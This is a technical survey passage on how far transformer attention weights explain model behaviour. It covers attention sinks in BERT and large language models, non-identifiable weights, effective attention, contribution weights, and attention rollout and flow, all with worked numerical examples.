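Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, came across BERT's attention to the separator while trying to store the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, with less precision. A few extremely large activations made this difficult. In late layers, more than 97% of these outliers were at separators, full stops and commas. A head linked to many of them gave almost all its attention weight to such tokens. Their value vectors were small, so the head left the residual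 stream nearly unchanged. On other inputs, it gave some weight to a few other tokens and updated the residual stream for only part of the text.

Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the softmax leads to the extreme activations. Its weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to add comes closest to adding nothing by putting them on a token with a tiny value vector. But the softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero. In their account, training keeps pushing the scores further apart to shrink those weights, and this produces the extreme activations.

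They tested the idea by retraining BERT with two alternatives to standard attention. One stretches the softmax's output slightly and clips it, which allows weights of exactly zero. The other multiplies each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The largest activations fell from 735 to 21.5 with clipping and 39.2 with the gate. Both models also predicted missing words slightly better, with perplexities (a measure of error) of 4.39 and 4.45, against 4.49 for the original. Because the experiment changed the supposed cause, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, it measured outliers rather than the total weight on separators, and clipping did not work well in OPT, a language model that generates text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, classes BERT's separator as an early attention sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the sink token's value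 vector in language models also has much smaller variance than those of other tokens.

### Different weights with exactly the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, gave a more general reason to doubt heat-maps. They proved that a head's attention weights are not identifiable when the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vector by more than one, meaning that other valid weights would produce exactly the same output.

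Take one query in a text of $n$ tokens, and add a change $\delta_j$ to the weight $\alpha_j$ of each token. The output stays the same and the weights remain valid if

$$\sum_j \delta_j \tilde v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0, \qquad \alpha_j + \delta_j \ge 0$$

In BERT's base version, a value vector has 64 numbers. The output matrix turns these into 768 numbers but cannot add independent directions, so the projected value vectors all lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions, however many tokens there are. The matrix that lists them therefore has a rank of at most 64.

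The first condition thus amounts to at most 64 independent equations, and requiring the changes to sum to zero adds one more. For a text of $n$ tokens, the solutions form a space of at least $n - 65$ dimensions, so nonzero solutions always exist when the text has 66 or more tokens. A text of 122 tokens, the average in the Wikipedia data, has at least 57 independent ways to change the weights. The weights also can't be negative, but this only limits the size of the change. Every softmax weight is above zero, so one can shrink any solution until all the changed weights are positive. Every smaller multiple also works, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

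The smallest example has three tokens with the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their values. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. The middle token has the largest weight in the first case and the smallest in the second. Adding $(t, -2t, t)$ to the weights leaves the output at 2 for any $t$, so the middle token's weight could be anything between 0 and 1.

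Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights, and the ones they found changed the prediction slightly. Brunner and colleagues' alternatives leave the head's output exactly the same, so nothing later in the model changes. But their proof doesn't guarantee that the alternatives are far from the original weights. Weights can't go below zero, so, as Brunner and colleagues acknowledge, there is little room for change when some weights are already close to zero. Suppose a head gives 0.99 to the separator. The other tokens have almost no weight to lose, so moving much of the 0.99 to them preserves the output only if the vectors of the tokens that receive it average out to roughly the separator's vector, which the proof gives no reason to expect.

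### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed splitting the weights into effective attention, which affects the output, and a part that cancels out when the head adds up the value vectors. They compute effective attention by projecting the weights onto the space of changes that satisfy $\sum_j \delta_j \tilde v_j = 0$ and subtracting the result from the weights. Effective attention has the smallest sum of squares of any set of coefficients that gives the same output.

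With values of 1, 2 and 3, both sets of weights above have an effective attention of (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). These numbers give the right output, since 1/7 + 4/7 + 9/7 = 2, but they sum to 6/7 rather than 1. Effective attention can also contain negative numbers, which a softmax cannot produce.

Brunner and colleagues recomputed the average attention of BERT's heads in this way, using Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia data. The peak at the separator in the middle layers disappeared, and so did the sharp peak at punctuation in layers 10 to 12. In a passage about the children of soldiers, one head's attention to the separator and classification tokens vanished. Apart from weights between neighbouring words, the largest that remained linked "make" to "them", 48 positions away. Brunner and colleagues warned against reading much into a single example.

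The separator's peak can disappear from effective attention even if the head could not have put that weight elsewhere without changing its output. In the earlier example "The soup burned", the head gives "The" a weight of 0.67, and no other valid weights produce the same output. Yet the effective attention is 0.03 for "The", 0.31 for "soup" and 0.09 for "burned". "The" almost disappears because its value vector is short and points the same way as that of "soup", so a small increase for "soup" can replace it once the numbers no longer have to sum to 1. The separator's peak probably disappears for a similar reason, given the short value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

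Kobayashi and colleagues point out that effective attention also depends on the length of the text. Up to 64 tokens, the value vectors are normally all linearly independent, so nothing cancels and effective attention is identical to ordinary attention. In a short text, the separator would keep its full weight even if its vector were tiny. Multiplying each attention weight by the norm of its vector avoids this problem.

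Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison after training BERT further on each of five language tasks. They used a classifier from earlier research to sort attention maps by their visual pattern. The share of maps with vertical stripes, which mostly indicate attention to separators and other special tokens, fell from 32% to 13% on a paraphrase task and from 36% to 14% on a sentence-similarity task, but only from 18% to 15% on film-review sentences. In the last layer, much of the weight on the separator and punctuation shifted to nouns, pronouns and verbs.

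The paraphrase result is larger than the theory suggests. Brunner and colleagues give an average length of 58 tokens for another part of the same dataset, and for texts that short the two kinds of attention should match. The calculation may have included padding, the blank tokens that fill short inputs up to a fixed length. The classifier was also trained on ordinary attention maps, so it may be less accurate on effective ones, which can contain negative numbers.

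Sun and Marasović found that the classification token kept its attention, whereas that attention vanished in Brunner and colleagues' earlier example, and Kobayashi and colleagues had found the token's contributions small. The further training on a specific task may explain the difference, since both earlier analyses used BERT before any such training. It gives the classification token a new role, because the model makes its final decision from that token's vector.

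Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, later proposed a different projection, which removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the weights' sum. They call the result efficient attention and argue that it restores attention as an explanation because it is unique. They also claim to prove that efficient attention weights are never negative, but this is wrong. If three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3 and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the third token's efficient attention weight is −0.15.

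The table compares the two projections for the original example.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Another set | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Effective attention | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Efficient attention | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

All four rows give an output of 2, but they rank the tokens in four different ways. Each projection gives a unique answer only because of how it is defined, and the head's output provides no reason to prefer either definition. The model used one particular set of weights, which anyone can inspect, but both projections discard information about which set it was.

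### Weights that the queries and keys can produce

Brunner and colleagues' proof holds the value vectors fixed and lets the attention weights vary freely, but the head's queries and keys may be unable to produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter raise the same objection to overwriting weights by hand.

In the three-token example, whether one head can produce different weights with the same output depends on the keys. If the keys are the single numbers 0, 1 and 0, a query of 1.10 produces the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and a query of −0.69 produces (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and both give an output of 2. If the keys are 0, 1 and 2, only a query of 0 gives that output, and the weights are then all equal. A rough count suggests that real heads are usually closer to the second case. With the keys and values fixed, a BERT head can vary only the 64 numbers in its query, and it has to match an output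 with up to 64 independent numbers. One would therefore not generally expect a continuous range of alternative weights.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, studied how queries and keys limit the full set of weights a head can produce. The scores for every pair of positions form a matrix whose rank cannot exceed the length of the key, which was 64 in their model. They trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review. They then calculated the scores each set would require. Every set required a score matrix of rank higher than 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

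However, Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the alternatives at random, and a random matrix almost always has a high rank. So the experiment shows that alternatives the head could produce are rare, but not that none exist. The researchers still considered ordinary attention weights too likely to be non-unique to serve as explanations.

As remedies, they proposed shorter keys, which restrict the weights a head can produce, and longer value vectors, which make it harder for changes in the weights to cancel out. Neither change made their classifiers less accurate. On IMDB, shortening the keys from 64 numbers to one raised accuracy from 80.3% to 88.4%. In a version with value vectors of 512 numbers, the weights were identifiable for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. But even a head with identifiable weights can put nearly all of its weight on a separator whose value vector is close to zero.

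## Language models' attention to the first token

In language models that generate text, attention heads treat the first token much as BERT's heads treat the separator. The first token is often a special token that marks the beginning of every text, but an ordinary word in that position also becomes an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, the essential property of a sink is that it receives a very large share of attention although it carries little information.

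### How many heads have a sink

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token an average weight above 0.3 over all the queries in a 64-token text. A head that spread its weight evenly over the visible positions would give the first token an average of 0.07, about a quarter of the threshold. The table shows the share of heads that exceed the threshold.

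| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Sinks form even when the text is meaningless, so they can't depend much on what the first token means. They also appear in a model with only 14 million parameters, and training a model to follow instructions hardly changes them. The last column has zeros because its texts repeat one token. An average of identical vectors is the same vector, so every position ends up with the same vector as the first, and all the positions share the attention. GPT-2 differs because it adds a learned vector for each position, which makes the copies distinguishable.

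Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the beginning-of-sequence token, and that 80% of the model's heads form strong sinks. In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone measured an average weight of 0.71 on the first token. A heat-map averaged over that model's heads would therefore give the first token more than twice as much weight as all the other tokens together.

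### Why the weight goes to the first token

As with BERT's separator, the usual explanation is that the softmax weights must sum to 1. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models with a sigmoid instead, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without fixing their sum. No sinks formed in these models, which had up to 1 billion parameters. In a softmax model with about 60 million parameters, sinks emerged between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and then became more pronounced.

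The softmax explains why a head needs somewhere to put spare weight, but where that weight goes depends on the mask. Under causal masking, the first token is the only one that every query can attend to. When Gu and colleagues trained a model in which the first five tokens formed a prefix that all later tokens could attend to, sinks appeared among the prefix tokens and not only on the first. In diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, the sinks move and often fall on mask tokens or white space. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that adding one sink token at a fixed position consistently improved these models.

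Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest. The head therefore changes the residual stream a good deal after an apostrophe, and putting its weight on the beginning-of-sequence token lets it change the stream very little otherwise.

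They also argue that deep models need sinks to stop positions from becoming too alike. Every head averages information from several positions, and dozens of layers of averaging can blur the differences between them. Their argument rests on a bound on how much a small change to token $i$ can alter the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

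The sum covers every route from $i$ to $j$. Each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the heads' weights for one step of the route, plus a term for the residual stream, and $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. A head that gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token has 0.2 left for all other positions, so a route through two such heads carries at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The bound treats the weights as fixed, although changing a token can also change them.

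To check this in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change altered the vectors at other positions much more without the beginning-of-sequence token. Some of this difference may be because removing the token disrupts the model in general, since the model had presumably come to rely on it during training.

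### Very large activations

The first token's vector usually contains a few numbers, called massive activations, that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise and how they lead to attention sinks.

The first position can attend only to itself, so nothing else in the text affects its vector. In an early layer, the feed-forward network makes a few of the vector's numbers extremely large. These massive activations stay in the residual stream through the middle layers, until one or more late layers cancel them by adding numbers of opposite sign. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them, because in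 early layers these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

Normalisation then makes the first token's vector nearly the same in every text. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. Suppose the first tokens of two texts have the vectors (1000, 2, −1, 3) and (1000, −4, 2, 1). Rescaled to a length of 2, both are almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0). The first token's key is therefore nearly constant, and training can move a head's queries towards it, making the first token a default target. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B this key is shorter than other tokens' keys, so the high scores come from its direction, which is close to that of the queries. The first token's value vector is also short, like that of BERT's separator.

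Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations in Qwen3-4B appear abruptly in one layer and sinks appear in the next, an order that fits this account.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in Llama-3.2-1B, one of the 2,048 numbers entering an early feed-forward network switches on the massive activations. When they overwrote it with a sufficiently negative value, the massive activations disappeared, and the first token's average weight in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. Part of the remaining weight must be due to causal masking, since attention spread evenly over the visible tokens would give the first token an average of 0.29 in a ten-token sentence. Mao, Chen and colleagues disagree with Sun and colleagues' account of the amplification, which assumes that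 a function inside the feed-forward network leaves its inputs almost unchanged for these tokens. That assumption was roughly true in only one of six models.

Sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch many times, changing one part of the design or training each time. They used the same threshold of 0.3 but counted a sink anywhere in the first half of the text.

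| Version of the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each number separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate computed from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate with fixed values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
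| Trained to predict only positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. In the last row, the largest activation grew tenfold while most of the sinks disappeared. Standard models evidently use massive activations to form sinks, but sinks can also form without them.

The gates are better evidence of what sinks do. Like the gate that Bondarenko and colleagues added to BERT, they let a head add nothing without putting its weight on a sink. Sinks almost vanished when the model computed the gate from the current vector, but a gate with the same value for every text made little difference. A single gate shared by all the heads was also less effective and left sinks in 31.2% of them. These results are what we would expect if sinks let each head switch itself off on some inputs and not others.

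Sun and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words by keeping weight off distant ones. A model that never has to predict from a short context would benefit less from this. But they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and the models in that row were never trained to predict from contexts that short, so their heads may behave differently further into a text. Barbero and colleagues report stronger sinks in models trained on longer contexts, but in Sun and colleagues' runs, raising the maximum length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens left the share of heads with a sink at 46%, as long as the training included short contexts.

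### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weight multiplies a token's attention weight by the length of its projected value vector relative to the output, and by the cosine between that vector and the output, called alignment. It is most useful in cases like this, where most of the attention weight goes to a token with a short value vector.

Suppose a head attends to a sink and one word, and each value is a single number. If the sink contributes −0.08 and the word contributes 0.40, the output is −0.08 + 0.40 = 0.32.

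| Position | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Word | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.25 |

In one dimension, the alignment can only be 1 or −1. The formula gives 0.8 × (0.1 / 0.32) × (−1) = −0.25 for the sink and 0.2 × (2 / 0.32) × 1 = 1.25 for the word. The word accounts for more than the whole output because the sink cancels part of what the word adds.

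The same formula works for a whole layer if the layer's total output replaces the head's. The contributions then sum to 1 over all heads and positions, so a head that adds little to the layer's output has little effect on the result, whereas a plain average of attention weights counts every head equally. By this measure, the first token's average contribution in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.14, about a fifth of its average attention weight of 0.71. The paper prints the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, so one of the two rows may be a mistake. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the contribution was 0.24 and the weight was 0.63.

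Cunningham and Cirone then tested how well each factor, or product of factors, predicts contributions in Llama-3.1-8B. For each one, they fitted a straight line to 5 million sampled contributions. The table gives the share of the variance that each line explains on a collection of educational web pages.

| Predictor | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5.5% | 7.9% | 44.9% |
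| Weight × relative length | 48.9% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Weight × alignment | 30.5% | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Relative length × alignment | 2.0% | 72.5% | 2.1% |

The figure of 5.5% is lower than the separate figures for the first token and for other tokens because it comes from fitting one line to both groups. First tokens have large weights but small contributions, while other tokens contribute far more per unit of weight. Leaving out the first token therefore makes attention weights much more informative, but they still explain less than half of the variance. Alignment accounts for most of the rest. The results were nearly the same on school mathematics problems.

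These regressions show how far attention weights are from contributions, but not whether the contribution formula measures something worth knowing. Cunningham and Cirone used removal tests to address that question. They ranked the tokens in each head by their average contribution to later positions, ignoring its sign. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and recorded the change in perplexity. If a ranking is good, removing the top tokens should change perplexity a lot and removing the bottom tokens should change it little. They compared contribution weights with attention weights and with two measures that multiply the attention weight by vector length.

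Contribution weights did best on both tests in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and attention weights did worst. Adding alignment brought the largest improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking tokens by contribution weights also allowed more low-ranked tokens to be removed before accuracy fell on question-answering tasks.

The main tests, however, left sinks out. Cunningham and Cirone did not remove any token whose vector pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the beginning-of-sequence token's, because deleting sinks does disproportionate damage to the attention-based rankings and would obscure the comparison for ordinary words. This makes the result more convincing, since contribution weights did better without the help of an easy case. But the tests removed tokens only by setting their value vectors to zero, which takes away exactly the term that the contribution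 formula measures, so the ranking may not hold for evicting cache entries or removing words from the prompt.

When sinks could be removed too, removing the tokens that received the most attention made the models' performance collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contributions made it decline more gradually. But in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, removing the tokens with the smallest contributions also hurt performance early on. Most of the measures ranked some of the sinks as unimportant, although the model depended on them.

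### Idle stores or active suppressors

A token can thus lack content and still be needed. Cunningham and Cirone showed this more directly by gradually shrinking the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, without changing anything else. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, so the vector does affect the model's predictions.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, defend the view that a sink is an idle store of spare attention. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

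$$y_i \approx (1 - \alpha_{i1}) \sum_{j > 1} \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{i1}} \, v_j$$

The sum is the output the head would produce without the sink, and the factor $1 - \alpha_{i1}$ scales it down like a gate. In the example above, the word alone would give an output of 2, and a sink weight of 0.8 reduces this to 0.40. On this view, the sink affects the output mainly through its weight rather than its value.

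Cunningham and Cirone argue that the first token's value vector also matters. Across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it points away from other tokens' value vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while those vectors have an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Many small weights on irrelevant words would therefore add up to a push in a common direction, which the sink opposes. In the example, this opposition accounts for the further reduction from 0.40 to 0.32.

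The two views differ on which sink weight gives a head its smallest output. If the sink only absorbed weight, the output would keep shrinking until the sink's weight reached 1. If the sink's value points the opposite way from the other tokens' contribution, the output is smallest at some lower weight. In the example, the output is $2 - 2.1\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the sink's weight, so it is zero at a weight of about 0.95 but −0.1 at a weight of 1. Cunningham and Cirone observed this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where heads produced their smallest outputs at sink weights well below 1.

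They also observe that, with the sink's value vector set to zero, the small head outputs all fell within the range of directions that ordinary value vectors occupy. This is less persuasive because it was almost bound to happen. Without the sink's term, the output is a sum of ordinary value vectors with positive weights. The rise in perplexity is better evidence, but it shows only that the model needs the vector, not why. Later layers may, for example, have adapted to a nearly constant vector present in every text.

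Fu and colleagues also set the first token's value vector to zero, after the model had filled its cache, and reached the opposite conclusion. When they did this in every head of Qwen3-8B, the average score on nine benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 64.1. They call the loss negligible, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 75.4 to 50.3. Qwen3-14B's average score fell by only one point. When they zeroed the vector only in heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.75, neither model's average score fell.

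The two experiments may be compatible. Cunningham and Cirone did not single out the heads with the strongest sinks, so the rise in perplexity they found could come mainly from heads that give the first token a moderate weight. In those heads, other tokens have enough weight for the sink's opposition to matter. Where nearly all the weight is on the first token, the idle-store view seems right, at least for benchmark scores. Repeating the perplexity test separately for heads with strong and moderate sinks in the same model would settle much of this, but nobody has done so yet.

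Evicting a sink from the cache is more drastic than setting its value to zero, because the sink's weight then moves to other tokens, as in the soup example. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an early finding that perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens drop out of the cache, which is why many eviction rules always keep them. Both views predict this damage, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Weakening sinks slightly can even help. When Shi and colleagues did this by masking some of the numbers that enter the attention layers of Qwen3-4B, scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

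A third view is that models use sinks to store information and retrieve it later. In a left-to-right model, the first token can only store information about itself, because causal masking prevents it from receiving anything from the rest of the text. The view is more plausible for later sinks, such as full stops, which Fu and colleagues note often gather information from the words before them. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes a similar argument about models that process both images and text, in which sinks can also form on image patches and may contain information about the whole scene.

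### Models with an explicit sink or gate

Some recent models give heads another way to add nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 include a learned number $b$ for each head in the denominator of the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_n e^{s_{in}}}$$

The extra term acts as a sink that has no value vector, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1. With $b = 3$, the weights in "The soup burned" would fall from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 instead use a gate computed from the current vector.

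Fu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with each design. Those with an explicit sink or a gate averaged 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than standard models across ten benchmarks. They suggest that standard heads have less room to distinguish between other tokens because they keep their queries close to the first token's key. The first token can still receive substantial attention in a model with an explicit sink, as in DeepSeek-V4.

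The two designs also change what a heat-map shows. With an explicit sink, a head that adds little puts small weights on every real token, so its heat-map is pale throughout. With a gate, the weights still sum to 1 when the gate is almost closed, so the heat-map can highlight a word even when the head passes on almost nothing from it.

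## Tracing attention through the layers of a verb-agreement model

Above the first layer of a transformer, each position's vector mixes information from several tokens, so a large attention weight on a position doesn't show which token's information the head used.

Brunner and colleagues measured how far the mixing goes in BERT's base version, using 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset. For each position $j$ and layer $l$, they computed how strongly the vector there responds to a small change in each input embedding, and divided by the total over all tokens:

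$$c_{ij}^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert \partial x_j^{(l)} / \partial x_i^{(0)} \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial x_j^{(l)} / \partial x_k^{(0)} \rVert}$$

A position's own token supplied a median of only 30.6% of the total contribution from all tokens after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. Even the last figure is well above the 1.7% that an even split over 58 tokens, the average length, would give. In the first three layers, the position's own token was always the largest single contributor, but in the last two, some other token contributed more at 30% of positions. Much of the remaining contribution came from nearby tokens.

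Another result in the same paper seems to suggest the opposite. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into input embeddings, then picked the nearest token in the same text, which was the right one 93% of the time. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have a stronger result for language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they proved that different texts lead to different internal vectors, found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from those vectors.

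Both findings can be true because a token can be recovered from a small part of the vector, as long as that part differs from one token to the next. A head's value vector, which has only 64 numbers in BERT, may also leave out that part. So the 93% figure doesn't justify treating a weight on a position in layer 10 as a weight on the word that started there.

### A task with a known answer

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace upper-layer attention back to the input words. They trained a transformer to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb is singular or plural, a task in which it is fairly clear which word should matter. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because "key" is singular, and "cabinets" is a distraction. The model had six layers of eight heads, vectors of 128 numbers and no causal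 mask. Like BERT, it used a classification token to make its prediction, and it was right 96% of the time.

They measured each token's effect on the answer with blank-out, a leave-one-out test that replaces each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word. They then compared the resulting ranking with the classification token's attention weights, averaged over heads, on 2,000 test sentences. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, and slightly negative in the third and fourth.

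Above the third layer the weights were almost equal, so the rankings there depended on tiny differences. The subject of the sentence could still have mattered in those layers, since many positions may contain information about it by then.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout treats each weight as the fraction of a position's information that comes from another position in the layer below. It first averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix $A_l$, whose row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position. To allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector upward, it then mixes $A_l$ in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$. Finally it multiplies the layers together:

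$$\hat A_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A_L \hat A_{L-1} \cdots \hat A_1$$

Row $i$ of $R$ estimates how much of each input token's information reaches position $i$ in the top layer. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from the token to that position, then adds up the results.

Take a model with two tokens and two layers, and consider position 1 at the top. In layer 1, position 1 gives weights of (0.2, 0.8) to the two tokens, and position 2 gives (0.9, 0.1). In layer 2, position 1 gives (0.9, 0.1) to the two positions. A heat-map of layer 2 would make token 1 look nine times as important as token 2. But position 1 consists mainly of token 2 by then, and multiplying the weights without any residual stream reverses the order:

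$$0.9 \times (0.2, 0.8) + 0.1 \times (0.9, 0.1) = (0.27, 0.73)$$

With the half share for the residual stream, the layer 1 rows become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.45, 0.55), the layer 2 row becomes (0.95, 0.05), and token 1 is ahead again:

$$0.95 \times (0.6, 0.4) + 0.05 \times (0.45, 0.55) = (0.59, 0.41)$$

If attention supplies a share $\lambda$ of each new vector and the residual stream supplies the rest, token 2 gets $0.9\lambda - 0.17\lambda^2$, which exceeds one half when $\lambda$ is above about 0.63. The attention weights don't include $\lambda$, yet with those weights fixed, which token ranks first depends entirely on it.

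Attention flow uses the same matrices $\hat A_l$ but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A standard maximum-flow algorithm computes how much could pass between each input token and the chosen position at the top. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and routes that share a pipe must share its capacity. In the example, token 1 can send 0.6 through position 1 and 0.05 through position 2, for a total of 0.65. Token 2 can send 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. The totals don't sum to 1 because the algorithm handles each token separately. Flow is also much slower than rollout. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by about 16 for flow, compared with 4 for rollout.

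The table shows the correlation with blank-out in the verb-agreement model when each method starts from the classification token at a given layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

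At the top layer, rollout and flow both rank the tokens far better than the raw weights do. The gain was smaller when Abnar and Zuidema used gradients as the reference instead, with scores of 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow, against 0.46 for the raw weights. They preferred flow, suggesting that its looser assumptions suit a calculation that already simplifies so much.

However, in this model, the raw weights in layer 1, which fall on unmixed tokens, ranked tokens about as well as rollout through all six layers. They scored 0.69 against rollout's 0.71 when compared with blank-out, and 0.53 against 0.54 when compared with gradients.

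Part of the pattern in the table also comes from the classification token. In layer 1, rollout halves every weight and adds 0.5 to the classification token's weight on itself. All the other tokens keep their order, so the classification token's move up the ranking must cause the correlation to fall from 0.69 to 0.32. One token can make that much difference in a short sentence. For example, moving one of 15 tokens from last place to first lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.63. The added weight fades as rollout passes through more layers, so some of the improvement between layers 1 and 6 may come from the classification token dropping back down the ranking.

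The methods did poorly on a larger model, DistilBERT. On 100 film-review sentences, Abnar and Zuidema found top-layer correlations with gradients of 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 between sentences. These low correlations may partly reflect a problem with gradients, since Neely and colleagues later found that saliency methods barely agree with one another on DistilBERT. Abnar and Zuidema reported no blank-out results for that model, so the evidence of success on verb agreement comes from a single small network trained only for that task.

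### How much attention adds to the residual stream

The half share is an assumption, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, tested it. They split the vector that leaves each attention block into a part that comes from other positions and a part that comes from the position itself, through either the residual stream or the head's attention to its own position. They then compared the lengths of the two parts:

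$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } i \rVert}$$

On Wikipedia text, the average ratio was 18.8% in BERT's base version and 16.2% in RoBERTa, a similar model. Giving attention a half share, as rollout does, would make the ratios 48.6% and 47.9%. The measured ratios are lower mainly because the vectors in the residual stream are much longer than those that attention adds to them. Normalisation reduces attention's share a little further. The ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers in BERT's base version, and it averaged 37% in a very small BERT but 15% in a large one.

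A ratio of 18.8% corresponds to $\lambda$ of roughly 0.2, because BERT's heads give about 97% of their weight to other positions. In the two-token example, the split would then be 0.83 for token 1 and 0.17 for token 2. Rollout therefore mixes tokens much faster than BERT does, at least by this measure.

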